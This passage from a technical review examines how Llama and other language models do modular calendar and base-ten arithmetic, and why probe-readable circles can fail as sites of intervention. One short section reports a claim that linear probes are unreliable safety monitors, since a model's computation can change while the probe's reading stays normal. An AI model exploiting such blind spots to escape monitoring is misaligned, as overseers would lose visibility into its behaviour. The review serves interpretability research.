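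According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain account of the same work, Llama adds in base ten by solving a small sum on each of its number circles, not by adding columns and carrying as people do on paper. For 6 + 8, the period-2 circle gives 0 + 0 = 0, the period-5 circle gives 1 + 3 = 4, and the period-10 circle gives 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 4. Together with the results from longer periods, these remainders identify 14. Both explanations therefore involve circles, but they differ on whether Llama does the addition on a circle with 12 steps.

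The 12-step and base-ten accounts lead to different predictions. On a 12-step circle, sums of 9 and 21 both lie at 270 degrees, which is September. If Llama had only that circle, later layers could not distinguish three months after June (6 + 3) from twelve months after September (9 + 12). On a period-10 circle, 9 lies at 324 degrees and 21 at 36. The 12-step account also predicts that passing December adds no difficulty, because adding four months is a third of a turn from either November or January. Only the base-ten account predicts that inserting the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a calendar question would produce February.

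### What it costs to pass December

The researchers asked questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with durations of up to two cycles (24 months, 14 days or 48 hours). They sorted the questions by the pre-modulo sum, which is the sum before wrapping round (8 + 6 = 14 in this example).

| Questions about | Sum in first cycle | Sum in second cycle | Sum in third cycle | All sums past the first cycle |
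|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% | 60.6% |

Llama gets every month question right when the answer falls in the same year, but only 55.0% when it has to pass December. The researchers take this as a sign that Llama treats the year as having a start and an end, unlike a circle.

Part of the gap comes from long durations, since every duration of 12 months or more passes December. The published totals allow a fairer comparison among durations of up to one cycle. For months, Llama correctly answers all 66 questions that stay within the year and 52 of the 78 (67%) that don't. For weekdays, it correctly answers 20 of the 21 that stay within the week and 25 of the 28 that don't, which is hardly a difference. For hours, the figures are 100% and 94%.

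The model version or the wording seems to matter too. In the test by Engels and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, a very similar model, missed only one of the 144 month questions, 78 of which pass December. The drop in accuracy on questions that pass December fits a separate, unreliable conversion step, but the evidence for base ten comes mainly from edits to the model's representations.

### Where Llama combines the month and the duration

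The researchers took the final token's whole vector at layer 15 from "two days after Monday" and put it into a question about five days after Thursday. In 81% of such swaps, Llama combined the duration from the first question with the starting day from the second, which here gives Saturday, two days after Thursday. So the duration reaches the final token by layer 15, and the starting day arrives a little later.

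To separate the two more finely, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which swaps only the contents of a trained subspace. If h₁ is the final token's vector on the question they edit and h₂ is the vector from another question, the edited vector is

h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors. Rᵀh gives the coordinates of h along them, so the edit replaces those coordinates without changing the rest of h. Training adjusts R but not Llama's weights.

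They trained separate subspaces for the starting month, the duration and the answer. If they copy from "three months after January" into "one month after July", swapping the starting month should give February, swapping the duration should give October, and swapping the answer should give April. The table shows how often Llama gave exactly the predicted answer at layer 18. They swapped the starting month and duration just before that layer's MLP, and the answer just after it.

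| Task | Starting point | Duration | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For ordinary addition, the "starting point" and "duration" are the two numbers being added. After the MLP, the success rate for the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points, so the MLP apparently replaces the separate inputs with something closer to an answer. The subspaces for hours and addition have 14 to 16 dimensions, about twice as many as those for weekdays and months.

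The training setup somewhat inflates these rates. The researchers drew pairs from the questions that Llama answers correctly, only about 70 for weekdays, and held back random pairs for testing. Nearly every question in the test pairs must also have appeared in training, so the 98% applies to new pairings of familiar questions.

The swaps also don't decide between the two accounts, because a model that turned a 12-step circle in layer 18 could produce the same results in all of them. But they show that Llama handles calendar questions and plain addition in the same layer and at the same token. The subspaces for different tasks also overlap far more than random ones would, which suggests that the tasks share a mechanism.

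The late appearance of the answer circle, in layers 22 to 25, is only weak evidence against the 12-step account. The researchers searched the top five principal components, but Engels and colleagues could not see Mistral's answer circle in the top components until they subtracted the separate effects of the starting day and the duration. It would be better to search layer 18 of Llama after the same subtraction.

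### Carrying sums between addition and the calendar

The best evidence that Llama adds in base ten comes from moving sums between tasks. The researchers merged the answer subspaces for addition and months into one, then swapped its contents between an addition prompt and a month question.

Copying from "6 + 8 =" into any month question should produce February. At layer 18, swaps into month, weekday and hour questions each gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, the rate was close to Llama's accuracy on ordinary questions. Llama named the month instead of outputting "14", so later layers must have converted the number. Larger sums failed more often, in much the same pattern as when Llama answers without a swap, so the copied sum seems to go through the usual conversion.

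In the other direction, the researchers copied from a month question into an addition prompt. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both mean March. They would have produced the same number if Llama had already reduced the sum to a position on a 12-step circle. Over 60% of swaps gave the pre-modulo sum, counting the "+100" echo, in which the model outputs 114 for 14. No swap raised the probability that Llama would name a month.

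This is hard to reconcile with a model that only turns the month circle, because 3 and 15 are the same point on that circle. The hours task also shows the sum being converted, since copying from its middle layers gives the pre-modulo sum and copying from later layers gives the wrapped hour.

The swaps also help explain why Llama has trouble when the answer passes December. For example, it gets "twenty months after October" wrong, although the sum is 10 + 20 = 30, which means June. When the researchers copied from month questions that Llama answers incorrectly, the correct sum came out in 63% of interventions, about the same rate as for month questions in general. So there is no sign that Llama adds worse on the questions it gets wrong. In many of these cases, it probably gets the right sum and then converts it to the wrong month.

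### Setting the phases of a sum

The swaps show that layer 18 holds a number, but the trained subspaces don't show how the layer stores it. To test whether it stores the number on circles, the researchers wrote new sums onto those circles.

The researchers began with plain addition. For each period T up to 150, they trained two linear probes on the final token's vector after prompts such as "8 + 5 =", one to predict sin(2πn/T) and the other cos(2πn/T), where n is the sum. The probes worked well for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. The signal was more spread out at long periods, and the researchers chose 50 and 100 partly because those periods fit a base-ten system.

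They then applied these probes to calendar questions, which had played no part in the training. Take "What month is four months after March?", where the sum is 7 and the answer is July. To make Llama answer June, the edit changes the sum to n′ = 6. At layer 18, for each chosen period:

1. Read the current sine and cosine, s and c, with the two probes.
2. Calculate the radius, r = √(s² + c²).
3. Calculate the target phase, θ = 2πn′/T.
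4. Move the sine reading to αr sin θ and the cosine reading to αr cos θ, where α is a scaling factor.

If w is the sine probe's direction, step 4 adds (αr sin θ − s) w/‖w‖² to the vector, and does the same for the cosine. (The formula in the main text of *Arithmetic in the Wild* divides by ‖w‖ instead of ‖w‖², which would reach the intended point only if the probe had length one. The algorithm in the appendix has the version given here.)

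For this example the phases change as follows:

| Period | Phase for 7 (July) | Phase for 6 (June) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 72° |
| 10 | 252° | 216° |
| 20 | 126° | 108° |
| 50 | 50.4° | 43.2° |

The researchers chose the periods for each task by how much the probes overlapped with that task's answer subspace. They used 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, the five periods in the table for months and hours, and all six for addition. None of these periods is a multiple of 7 or 12.

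Averaged over all the questions in a task, the edit moved probability to the intended answer for months, weekdays and hours as well as for plain sums. Editing the base-ten circles with probes trained on addition can therefore change which month Llama names. This edit is stricter than the one by Engels and colleagues in one respect, because it leaves everything outside the chosen planes unchanged.

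The averages don't show how much the results varied by prompt. The edit worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". The month targets ran only from 1 to 12, so the experiment never tested whether setting the sum to 14 produces February. The evidence that Llama converts sums above 12 comes instead from the swaps between tasks.

### What a tenfold scale does to the claim

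A larger problem is that the researchers set α to 10, which scaled each circle to ten times its measured radius.

If later layers got the sum only from these circles, α = 1 should be enough, because it would give the circles the phases that a real sum of 6 produces. Needing a much larger value suggests that the rest of the vector still supports the old answer, or that later layers recover the sum some other way. According to the paper, the circles at layer 18 may not fully override later computation. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in a footnote for this reason, but writes in the same article's conclusion that "the proof is in the steering".

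A rough calculation shows how much the scale α matters. Suppose later layers add up the evidence for each answer, and the circles normally supply a share p of it. After the edit, the circles support the new answer with strength αp, while everything else supports the old one with strength 1 − p, so the new answer wins if αp is greater than 1 − p. With α = 1, the circles must normally supply more than half of the evidence, but with α = 10 they need only supply more than one eleventh, or about 9%. Real layers don't add up evidence this neatly, but an edit at ten times the natural size can succeed even when the circles normally contribute little.

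An independent check supports both the effect and this worry. Yudin (2026), in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, retrained the probes with separate code and found the same six periods at layer 18. On questions that Llama gets right unaided, the target became the top answer 60% of the time for addition, 65% for months and 55% for weekdays, against chance rates of 4%, 8% and 14%. The addition rate is close to the 52% that Juan and colleagues got in the same model.

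The published scale turned out to be too large. In a separate sweep, Yudin found that α = 5 worked best:

| Target | α = 10 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 66% | 79% |
| Weekdays | 45% | 65% |

Success was highest at α = 5, fell at lower and higher values, and was near chance for calendar questions by α = 20. The weekday rate at the published setting varies between 44% and 55% across Yudin's experiments, so small differences mean little. By the same rough calculation, α = 5 requires the circles to supply about 17% of the evidence, which makes the claim a little stronger.

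Yudin then removed the twelve probe directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the six periods, and left the rest of the layer 18 vector in place. Accuracy hardly fell:

| Task | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 69% | 67% |
| Months | 66% | 62% |
| Addition | 92% | 86% |

So Llama can do nearly as well without these circles. New probes then found the same periods in other directions, and about 36 dimensions had to be removed before the probes could no longer decode the sum. The twelve original directions seem to be one copy among several, which would explain why an edit to them has to be so large.

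Yudin also concludes that layers 18 to 22 hold separate copies, but the results are hard to reconcile. In another test, removing twelve probe directions from layer 18, 19 or 20 alone cut weekday accuracy from 69% to about 25%. That contradicts the fall to only 67% at layer 18, unless the newly trained probes differ from the earlier ones in a way Yudin doesn't explain. Removing the probe directions from all eight layers from 15 to 22 left accuracy at 29%, slightly higher than removing them from a single layer. There is probably more than one copy, but we can't tell from these figures how much each contributes.

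Editing more layers at once did not help, even if several of them hold copies. When Yudin set the phases in layers 18 to 22 together, with α = 10 in each, success fell from 44% to 6% on weekdays and from 60% to 0% on months. Yudin attributes this to the size of the combined edit, which takes the activations far outside their usual range. Yudin could, however, move Llama's answer smoothly from Monday through to Friday by replacing the whole layer 18 vector with a series of averages from real questions. This updates every copy in that layer at its natural size, but it also changes far more than the circles.

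### How Llama numbers the weekdays

January is clearly month 1, but people disagree about whether the week starts on Sunday or Monday. Two experiments gave different answers for how Llama numbers the days. When the researchers copied sums from weekday questions into addition prompts, counting Monday as 1, the outputs were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. A sum of 6, for example, came out as 10. But when they set the phases directly, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They have no good explanation and call the situation "messy".

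The two numberings may be the same one seen through different edits. The phase-setting edit for weekdays uses only periods 2, 5 and 10, so it fixes the last digit of the sum and nothing else. A target of 2 could equally well mean 12. If Monday is 5, the following Monday is 12, and the rest of that week lines up too:

| Answer | Sum, counting Monday as 1 | The same sum, 4 higher | Phase-setting target |
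|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Sunday | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| Monday | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 9 | 13 | 3 |
| Wednesday | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Thursday | 11 | 15 | 5 |
| Friday | 12 | 16 | 6 |

Every target matches the last digit of the shifted sum. Sums in this range are also common in the questions, so it would make sense for Llama to convert a last digit of 2 as if it came from 12. The vectors that turn Llama's final activations into words show a similar pattern. Tuesday's vector is closest to the one for 16, and Saturday's resembles those for 20 and 30.

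This would remove the contradiction between the two experiments but leave the shift of 4 unexplained. The researchers also chose each numbering after looking at the results, so the weekday evidence for the base-ten account is less convincing than the month evidence. Still, one shift that fits a whole series of sums is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### The same 28 neurons

The adding seems to depend on the same few neurons whatever the question is about. To find them, the researchers gave each neuron in the layer 18 MLP a score,

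‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

where d is the direction in which the neuron writes and R spans the answer subspace for a task. The score is 1 if the neuron writes entirely inside that subspace and 0 if it writes entirely outside it. With a cut-off of 0.4, which they picked by eye, 28 neurons qualified for addition, about 0.2% of the MLP. Another 16 could have qualified for months and 15 for weekdays if Llama had separate machinery for them. In fact, every neuron that qualified for months or weekdays was already among the 28, and so were all but one of the 26 for hours.

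The effect on accuracy also carries over. The table covers durations up to one cycle, and "only the 28" means the researchers set every other neuron in that MLP to zero.

| Task | Unedited | Only the 28 | Without the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

Removing the neurons also cut accuracy from 95% to 50% on a reworded prompt that begins "Today is" and asks what day it will be.

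Some damage was to be expected, because the researchers selected neurons that write to a subspace they already knew controlled the answer. It is more informative that neurons selected on plain sums matter so much for months. Without them, Llama still answers calendar questions correctly far more often than it would by chance, so other neurons or layers must be able to do part of the computation.

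The neurons' responses also match what the base-ten account predicts. One neuron with period 10 responds in the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June, and seventeen hours after 16:00. With June as month 6, the inputs in all three end in 6 and 7. On a 24-hour circle, 06:00 and 16:00 are 150 degrees apart, so the circle would not explain why a neuron responds to them alike.

The sum comes from many neurons together. Each neuron writes along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the inputs. The contributions from neurons with the same period add up to a point on that period's circle. When the model adds four hours to 18:00, the total points roughly to the position of 22 on each circle the researchers plotted.

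### How this fits with the circle edit

All of this is consistent with the experiment in which Engels and colleagues moved the starting month around its circle, because they edited the month's token and the addition happens later, at a different token.

If an intervention moves August to November's position when Llama is asked which month comes six months after August, the answer should be May under both accounts. Llama could make half a turn around the month circle from November, or add 11 and 6 to get 17 and convert that to 5, the number for May.

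Engels and colleagues overstated the circles' role, at least for Llama 3.1 8B, by calling them the fundamental unit of computation in these questions. The answer circle in Mistral's late layers could just as well be the form in which the model writes its answer after adding. *Spokes, not a Ring* cites the Llama result to support the general point that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without computing with that circle.

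Llama may still use the month circle. It has to turn "August" into 8, and the circle edits suggest that the circle can supply the month for that step. The 12-step circle might also help turn 14 into February, since it reappears in the layers after the sum. The researchers did not study how Llama makes that conversion, although that step seems to fail most often.

The disagreement about Mistral also remains open, because the evidence for base ten comes from Llama 3.1 8B alone. Yudin found early signs of a partial version of the base-ten method in Qwen 2.5 7B, where only the probes for periods 2 and 100 were strong. The researchers tested only forward steps from a given date, so Llama may handle "four months before July", or the number of months from July to September, differently.

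Researchers could connect the two sets of results by combining the edits used in each. They would move August to November on the month circle, run Llama on the question up to layer 18, and then copy the sum into an addition prompt. An output of 17 instead of 14 would show that the month circle supplies the number that Llama adds.

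## Why can a circle be readable and still fail as a place to intervene?

A probe can show that a phase is present in the activations, but later layers may get the same information elsewhere or not use it. GPT-2 has a weekday circle but can't answer the calendar questions. Llama 3.1 8B answers nearly as well after Yudin removes the twelve probe directions that encode its sums.

### A probe prefers the cleaner copy

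Suppose a model stores the same quantity z, such as the cosine of a phase, along two directions. The coordinate along the first, p, equals z plus noise with standard deviation 0.1, and the coordinate along the second, q, equals z plus noise with standard deviation 0.3. Later layers use only q.

A linear probe fitted to predict z has no information about the later layers. It gives each copy a weight in proportion to 1 over its noise variance, so its estimate is about

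0.9p + 0.1q

This is a very accurate estimate of z. The smallest change to p and q that raises the estimate by 1 adds 1.10 to p and 0.12 to q, so the later layers receive only 12% of the intended change. The edit would have to be about eight times larger to raise q by 1. This may be one reason *Arithmetic in the Wild* had to scale its circles up tenfold when setting their phases. Removing the probe's direction also has little effect, because it leaves 88% of the signal in q.

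*When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) makes the same point in general terms. The best linear probe points along Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c is their covariance with the label, so its direction depends only on the activations and labels. The effect of a small edit depends on how steeply the output changes in the direction of the edit, which the later layers determine. The probe direction could coincide with the direction of steepest change, but training does not force it to.

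### Gemma has the circles but doesn't respond to them

The gap between reading a circle and intervening on it is especially clear in Gemma 4 12B. By layer 38 of 48, its activations form a clear ring ordered by the last digit of the answer. Yet when Juan and colleagues set the Fourier phases, they got the intended number in only about 5% of cases, against 52% in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers then compared the circles with the subspaces they had trained by swapping answers between prompts, which have 16 dimensions in Llama and 22 in Gemma. Let the columns of F span the Fourier directions and the columns of R span the trained subspace. They compute the singular value decomposition

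FᵀR = UΣVᵀ

and use the columns of RV as the new axes of the subspace. The first axis is the direction in the subspace that lies closest to the Fourier space. Each later axis is the closest one that is perpendicular to those before it. The subspace itself stays the same, so swapping all the axes has the same effect as before.

This is the ranking behind the earlier result that the first 11 axes recover about 84% of the full effect in Llama but only 23% in Gemma. The number 11 was probably chosen to match the size of the Fourier space. Periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 each give a sine and a cosine direction, except that the period-2 sine is zero at every whole number, which leaves 11. If so, the remaining axes are exactly perpendicular to the circles.

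Even the first 11 axes overlap only slightly with the circles' Fourier space, though more than expected by chance in both models. Their average squared cosine with that space is 2.6% in Gemma and 13% in Llama, compared with about 0.4% and 0.6% for random subspaces of the same sizes. This is why Juan and colleagues call Fourier geometry "a signature, not a causal basis". The circles indicate that the model represents a number, but they don't span the directions that control its answer.

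Timing also matters, because Gemma writes 52 as a 5 and then a 2, while Llama has a single token for it. Juan and colleagues gave Gemma additions and subtractions, both as text and as images. For each, they split the 22 directions into 9 that line up with the output weights for the ten digits and 13 that are perpendicular to those weights. The 13 perpendicular directions clearly encode the number, since after aligning them between two kinds of question, the researchers could pick out the right number from 20 candidates 75.5% of the time. Yet swapping only those 13 produced the full new answer in 3 to 6% of cases.

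The 13 directions act one token later, so a test of only the next token would make them look like another readable but unused representation. When the researchers took the values along the 9 directions from a prompt with the answer 52 and those along the 13 from a prompt with the answer 57, Gemma usually wrote 57. Across pairs of this kind, it gave the number from the 13 directions in 69% of cases and the number from the 9 in 4%. The 23% figure may also understate what the 11 Fourier-aligned directions contribute, because the measure requires every digit to be correct.

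### Dates that a probe can read

Fadnavis and colleagues asked questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?", to which the answer is 99. They fitted a probe to predict the sine and cosine of a date's position in the year, and it reached an R² of 0.996. They made their main edits at layer 1 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, where the R² was 0.981.

Both figures are less impressive than they look. A probe that recognised only the month and always predicted its midpoint would score about 0.977, so the probe at layer 1 captures little about the day within the month. An untrained version of Pythia 1.4B scored 0.956, which suggests that having different vectors for the twelve month names is enough for a high score.

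The researchers also trained a four-dimensional subspace at the same layer. They call the method DAS, but they look for the directions whose removal damages the answer most, while the other studies train for successful swaps.

Removing the probe's directions from Gemma 2 2B lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, while removing the four trained directions lowered it from 42% to zero. The table compares the trained subspace with random subspaces in all four models, but not with the probe's directions.

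| Model | Unedited | Without the trained four | Without a random four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 6% | 51.0% |

The angle between the probe's subspace and the trained subspace in Gemma 2 2B was about 88 degrees. You would expect this angle between two random subspaces, although Fadnavis and colleagues rely heavily on it. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of k/d, which corresponds to an angle of 88.3 degrees when k = 2 and d = 2,304.

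A subspace can be important even if it is at a large angle to the trained one. The top four principal components were also about 87 degrees from the trained subspace, and removing them reduced performance by 18.5 percentage points.

The removal test is more informative, but it can't distinguish a copy the model doesn't use from one it uses but can do without. Twelve month names can differ in up to eleven directions, so removing two directions could still leave the months distinguishable. A better test would be to write a new date into the probe's directions and see whether the answer changes, as Engels and colleagues did with weekdays.

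It is also unclear what the trained subspace contains. Removing it raised the model's loss on the correct answer by 69, whereas uniform guessing over Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 12. The edit therefore did much more damage than erasing the dates alone would, and the edited model no longer begins its answers with a whole number. At layer 1, the sparse autoencoder features closest to the subspace respond to forms of the verb "to be".

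However, the damage is fairly specific. The same edit left accuracy at 100% on simple arithmetic and counting questions, and lowered it from 37.5% to 27.5% on questions about removing some items from a group. So Gemma needs these four directions to answer this kind of date question, but the experiment does not show that they hold a date or a duration. Swapping their contents between two questions would test that.

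Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that a probe is not a reliable safety monitor on its own, because its reading could stay normal while the model's computation changes. The two-copy example shows this is possible, but their experiments are weaker evidence that it happened here, since they don't establish what the trained subspace computes.

### A peak in the spectrum may not even be readable

A good probe score shows that a linear map can recover the value. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak in the Fourier spectrum of the number vectors does not guarantee even this.

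To test for a period of 10, one can group the numbers by last digit and average the vectors in each group. The Fourier power at period 10 and its harmonics, divided by the number of vectors, equals the spread between these ten averages. If the power is zero, the averages coincide and no linear probe can beat chance. If the power is large, the averages are far apart, but the vectors for individual numbers may be scattered so widely around them that the groups overlap.

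Their proof uses a simple construction. Write a number as its last digit r plus ten times the rest, m, and represent it by

Ar + Bm

B has no effect on the power at period 10. With A = 1 and B = 3, the numbers 17, 24 and 31 all map to the same value, 10. The averages for the ten possible last digits remain evenly spaced, but no probe could distinguish the last digits 7, 4 and 1 from the value 10 alone.

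Real networks can have the same problem. Fu and colleagues trained three networks with about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested how well a linear probe could recover the last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network, scored 78. The LSTM stayed at chance despite its stronger peak.

A transformer was also trained on text in which every number had been replaced with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers. The spectral peaks still appeared, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. The frequency of each number in the text was therefore enough to produce the peaks.

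An edit based on such a peak would probably fail. If the numbers within each last-digit group are widely scattered, moving a vector from the average for numbers ending in 7 to the average for numbers ending in 2 is a small step by comparison, and later layers may not process the result as a number ending in 2. This probably isn't what went wrong in Gemma 4, because its activations form a clear ring ordered by last digit.

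### An edit can work for the wrong reason

An edit can also have the opposite problem, changing the answer through directions the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and illustrate it with a network that copies its input. An input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value never affects the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

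If we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5 along an equal blend of the first two directions, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third value would also give 5, but this patch changes the output through the second value, which never carries the input in an ordinary run.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The prompt mentions Mary and John and ends just before naming the person John gives something to, so the model should answer Mary. They trained a single direction to represent which name came first, and swapped its value between prompts with the names in opposite orders. A successful swap makes the model answer John. The table shows how much each edit reduced Mary's logit lead over John. A reduction of more than 100% means that John overtakes Mary on average.

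| What the edit replaces | Reduction in the lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in an MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

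In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the part of the direction that can't affect the output is removed, and replacing the whole activation doesn't produce the effect. The residual stream direction passes both checks.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and criticise the test. They apply it to the third direction of the copying network, the one that carries the input. Removing the part that can't affect the output changes this direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the new direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right direction.

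The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, and the output is then 5, so the right direction passes the test. But the blend of the first two directions also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test can't distinguish them in this network. This supports the broader objection. Makelov and colleagues also say the distinction is artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden values would reverse the roles.

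Wu and colleagues also argue that changing 4% of answers amounts to finding nothing in the MLP. If Mary's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, her lead shrinks by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components often share a signal, so one that accounts for half the shift could matter. The whole-MLP result seems to be stronger evidence than either figure, because if the layer normally supplied the name order, changing all of it should have some effect.

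Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues point out that it might just produce the answer it was trained on. They do agree about the residual stream, where their own trained direction changed 70% of answers, compared with 4% in the MLP.

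### Which controls rule this out?

The main calendar and number edits change the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. Everything that earlier layers add at a token passes through this stream, so information at that token cannot bypass the edit, although it can still do so through other tokens.

An edit is also less likely to rely on a dormant direction if the researchers did not train it to change the answer. Engels and colleagues fitted their probe only to read the day, and Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix only to match the activations. Either fit could still include a dormant direction by accident, but training on the answer favors any direction that changes the answer, including dormant ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark's removal test is further evidence that the helix directions are not dormant, because removing them did a lot of harm, and removing normally dormant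 directions should do little.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* found its subspaces by training on answers, so interventions on them could work through a dormant pathway. The paper's best control against this is a transfer between tasks, in which the sum from "6 + 8 =" makes Llama answer February. The researchers trained the addition and month subspaces separately, and neither was trained to turn a sum into a month, so a dormant pathway would produce the right month only by luck.

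Its phase-setting edit provides weaker evidence. The probes were trained on plain addition, so they were not tuned to the calendar questions, but the edit's tenfold scale could still activate a dormant direction. Such a direction has little effect at the values that ordinary prompts produce but can have a large effect at values ten times larger. The same concern applies to Levy and Geva's factor of 19.

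Juan and colleagues compared their trained subspaces with random ones of the same size. This shows the effect is specific to certain directions, but not that the model normally uses those directions, because they didn't train the random ones to change the answer. A fairer comparison would be a subspace trained in the same way at a site the model shouldn't need.

They found better evidence against a dormant pathway by following an edit through the later layers. They swapped the 13 directions in Gemma, measured how the activations changed while the model wrote the second digit, and compared that change with the difference between ordinary runs that gave the two answers. Along the digit directions, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.11 at layer 44, 0.72 at layer 45 and 0.85 at the last layer. So the edit ends up with much the same effect inside the model as a real change of answer,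 which we wouldn't expect from a dormant pathway.

The date-duration study has no comparable check. Its random subspaces and non-calendar questions show that the damage is specific, but the edit sets the four coordinates to zero rather than to their average. Those coordinates may have nearly the same non-zero value on every date question. If later layers depend on that value, zeroing the coordinates would ruin the answers even though they carry no information about the dates. Replacing them with their average would leave the answers intact in that case, but would still lower accuracy if the coordinates carried the dates.

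## Where in the network do the edits work, and how do Mistral, Llama and GPT-J differ?

Editing a circle that the model uses can still fail if the edit comes too late. Each token has its own residual stream, and the model computes its answer from the last token's stream. In "Two days from Monday is", the stream at "is" contains no information about Monday until an attention head copies it from Monday's vector. Later edits to that vector don't change what the head copied.

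Suppose a single head in layer 17 copies the day to the final token. If an edit changes Monday to Thursday at layer 10, the head copies Thursday. The same edit at layer 20 changes a vector that no longer affects the answer. If heads in layers 15 and 17 both copy the day, an edit at layer 16 leaves the final token with Monday from the first head and Thursday from the second. This is why the effect of an edit usually fades over a few layers.

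### When the inputs reach the final token

The table compares the reported depths. The GPT-J row is for addition and the others are for calendar questions. Layer numbers start at 0, so the last layer of a 32-layer model is layer 31.

| Model | Total layers | Inputs copied to final token | Inputs combined | Answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 15–17 | not located | 20–25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15–17 | not located | 20–25 |
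| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | from 15 | 18 | 22–25 |
| GPT-J | 28 | mostly 9–14 | 14–18 | 19–27 |

Copying starts about 47% of the way through the Llama models and 32% of the way through GPT-J. An edit to an input at layer 12 therefore comes before copying starts in Llama, but it is partly too late in GPT-J because copying has already begun.

Engels and colleagues give layers 15 to 17 for both Mistral and Llama 3, but their appendix, which lists the attention heads with the largest effects for each model and task, suggests that the models differ slightly. The list for Llama on months has the same top four heads as the list labelled Mistral on weekdays, and the other two lists share a different set. Head numbers don't correspond across models, so the weekday labels are almost certainly swapped. With the labels corrected, the main copying heads are in layers 15, 16 and 18 in Llama 3 and mostly in layer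 17 in Mistral.

Work on ordinary arithmetic supports this correction. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how long Llama 3 8B can wait before moving any numbers. They used sums such as 42 + 20 + 15 and restricted the model in three stages:

1. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's vector with its average over prompts that have the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. The token for 20 still represents 20, but carries nothing about 42 or 15.
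2. In layers 15 and 16, they let only the final token read from the others.
3. From layer 17 on, they cut the final token off from the others too, apart from the marker that begins every prompt.

The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right. Extending the first stage by one more layer made performance collapse. Five of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 were enough to keep accuracy at 95.5%, and three of those mostly attend to one number each. Engels and colleagues found that two of these three are also the top two heads for month questions in Llama 3. These two heads therefore apparently carry both numbers and calendar terms.

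GPT-J moves its numbers earlier and over more layers. The best compromise Mamidanna and colleagues found was nine layers of waiting followed by eight of transfer, with which the model still solved only 65% of the two-number sums it had originally got right. Llama 3 kept 85% on the same task with two layers of transfer. GPT-J's transfer range, layers 9 to 16, is consistent with the location of the heads that Kantamneni and Tegmark found by a different method.

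These depths also depend on the prompt. The restricted Llama 3 did as well as the full model on "The sum of 3 and 4 is", but got almost nothing right when the same sum appeared in a story about cookies or a line of Python, where the full model got over 99% right. An edit may therefore work at different depths in ordinary text than it does on a single template.

### Arriving is not the same as adding

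Yan located the handover in Llama 3 8B in another way, using three-digit sums that fit in one token. Given two prompts that the model answers correctly, for example with 420 and 661, Yan copied the final token's whole vector from the first run into the second and checked whether the model then answered exactly 420. This never worked up to layer 16 and always worked from layer 17. Copying the vectors of all the other tokens instead worked about 99% of the time up to layer 16 and almost never afterwards.

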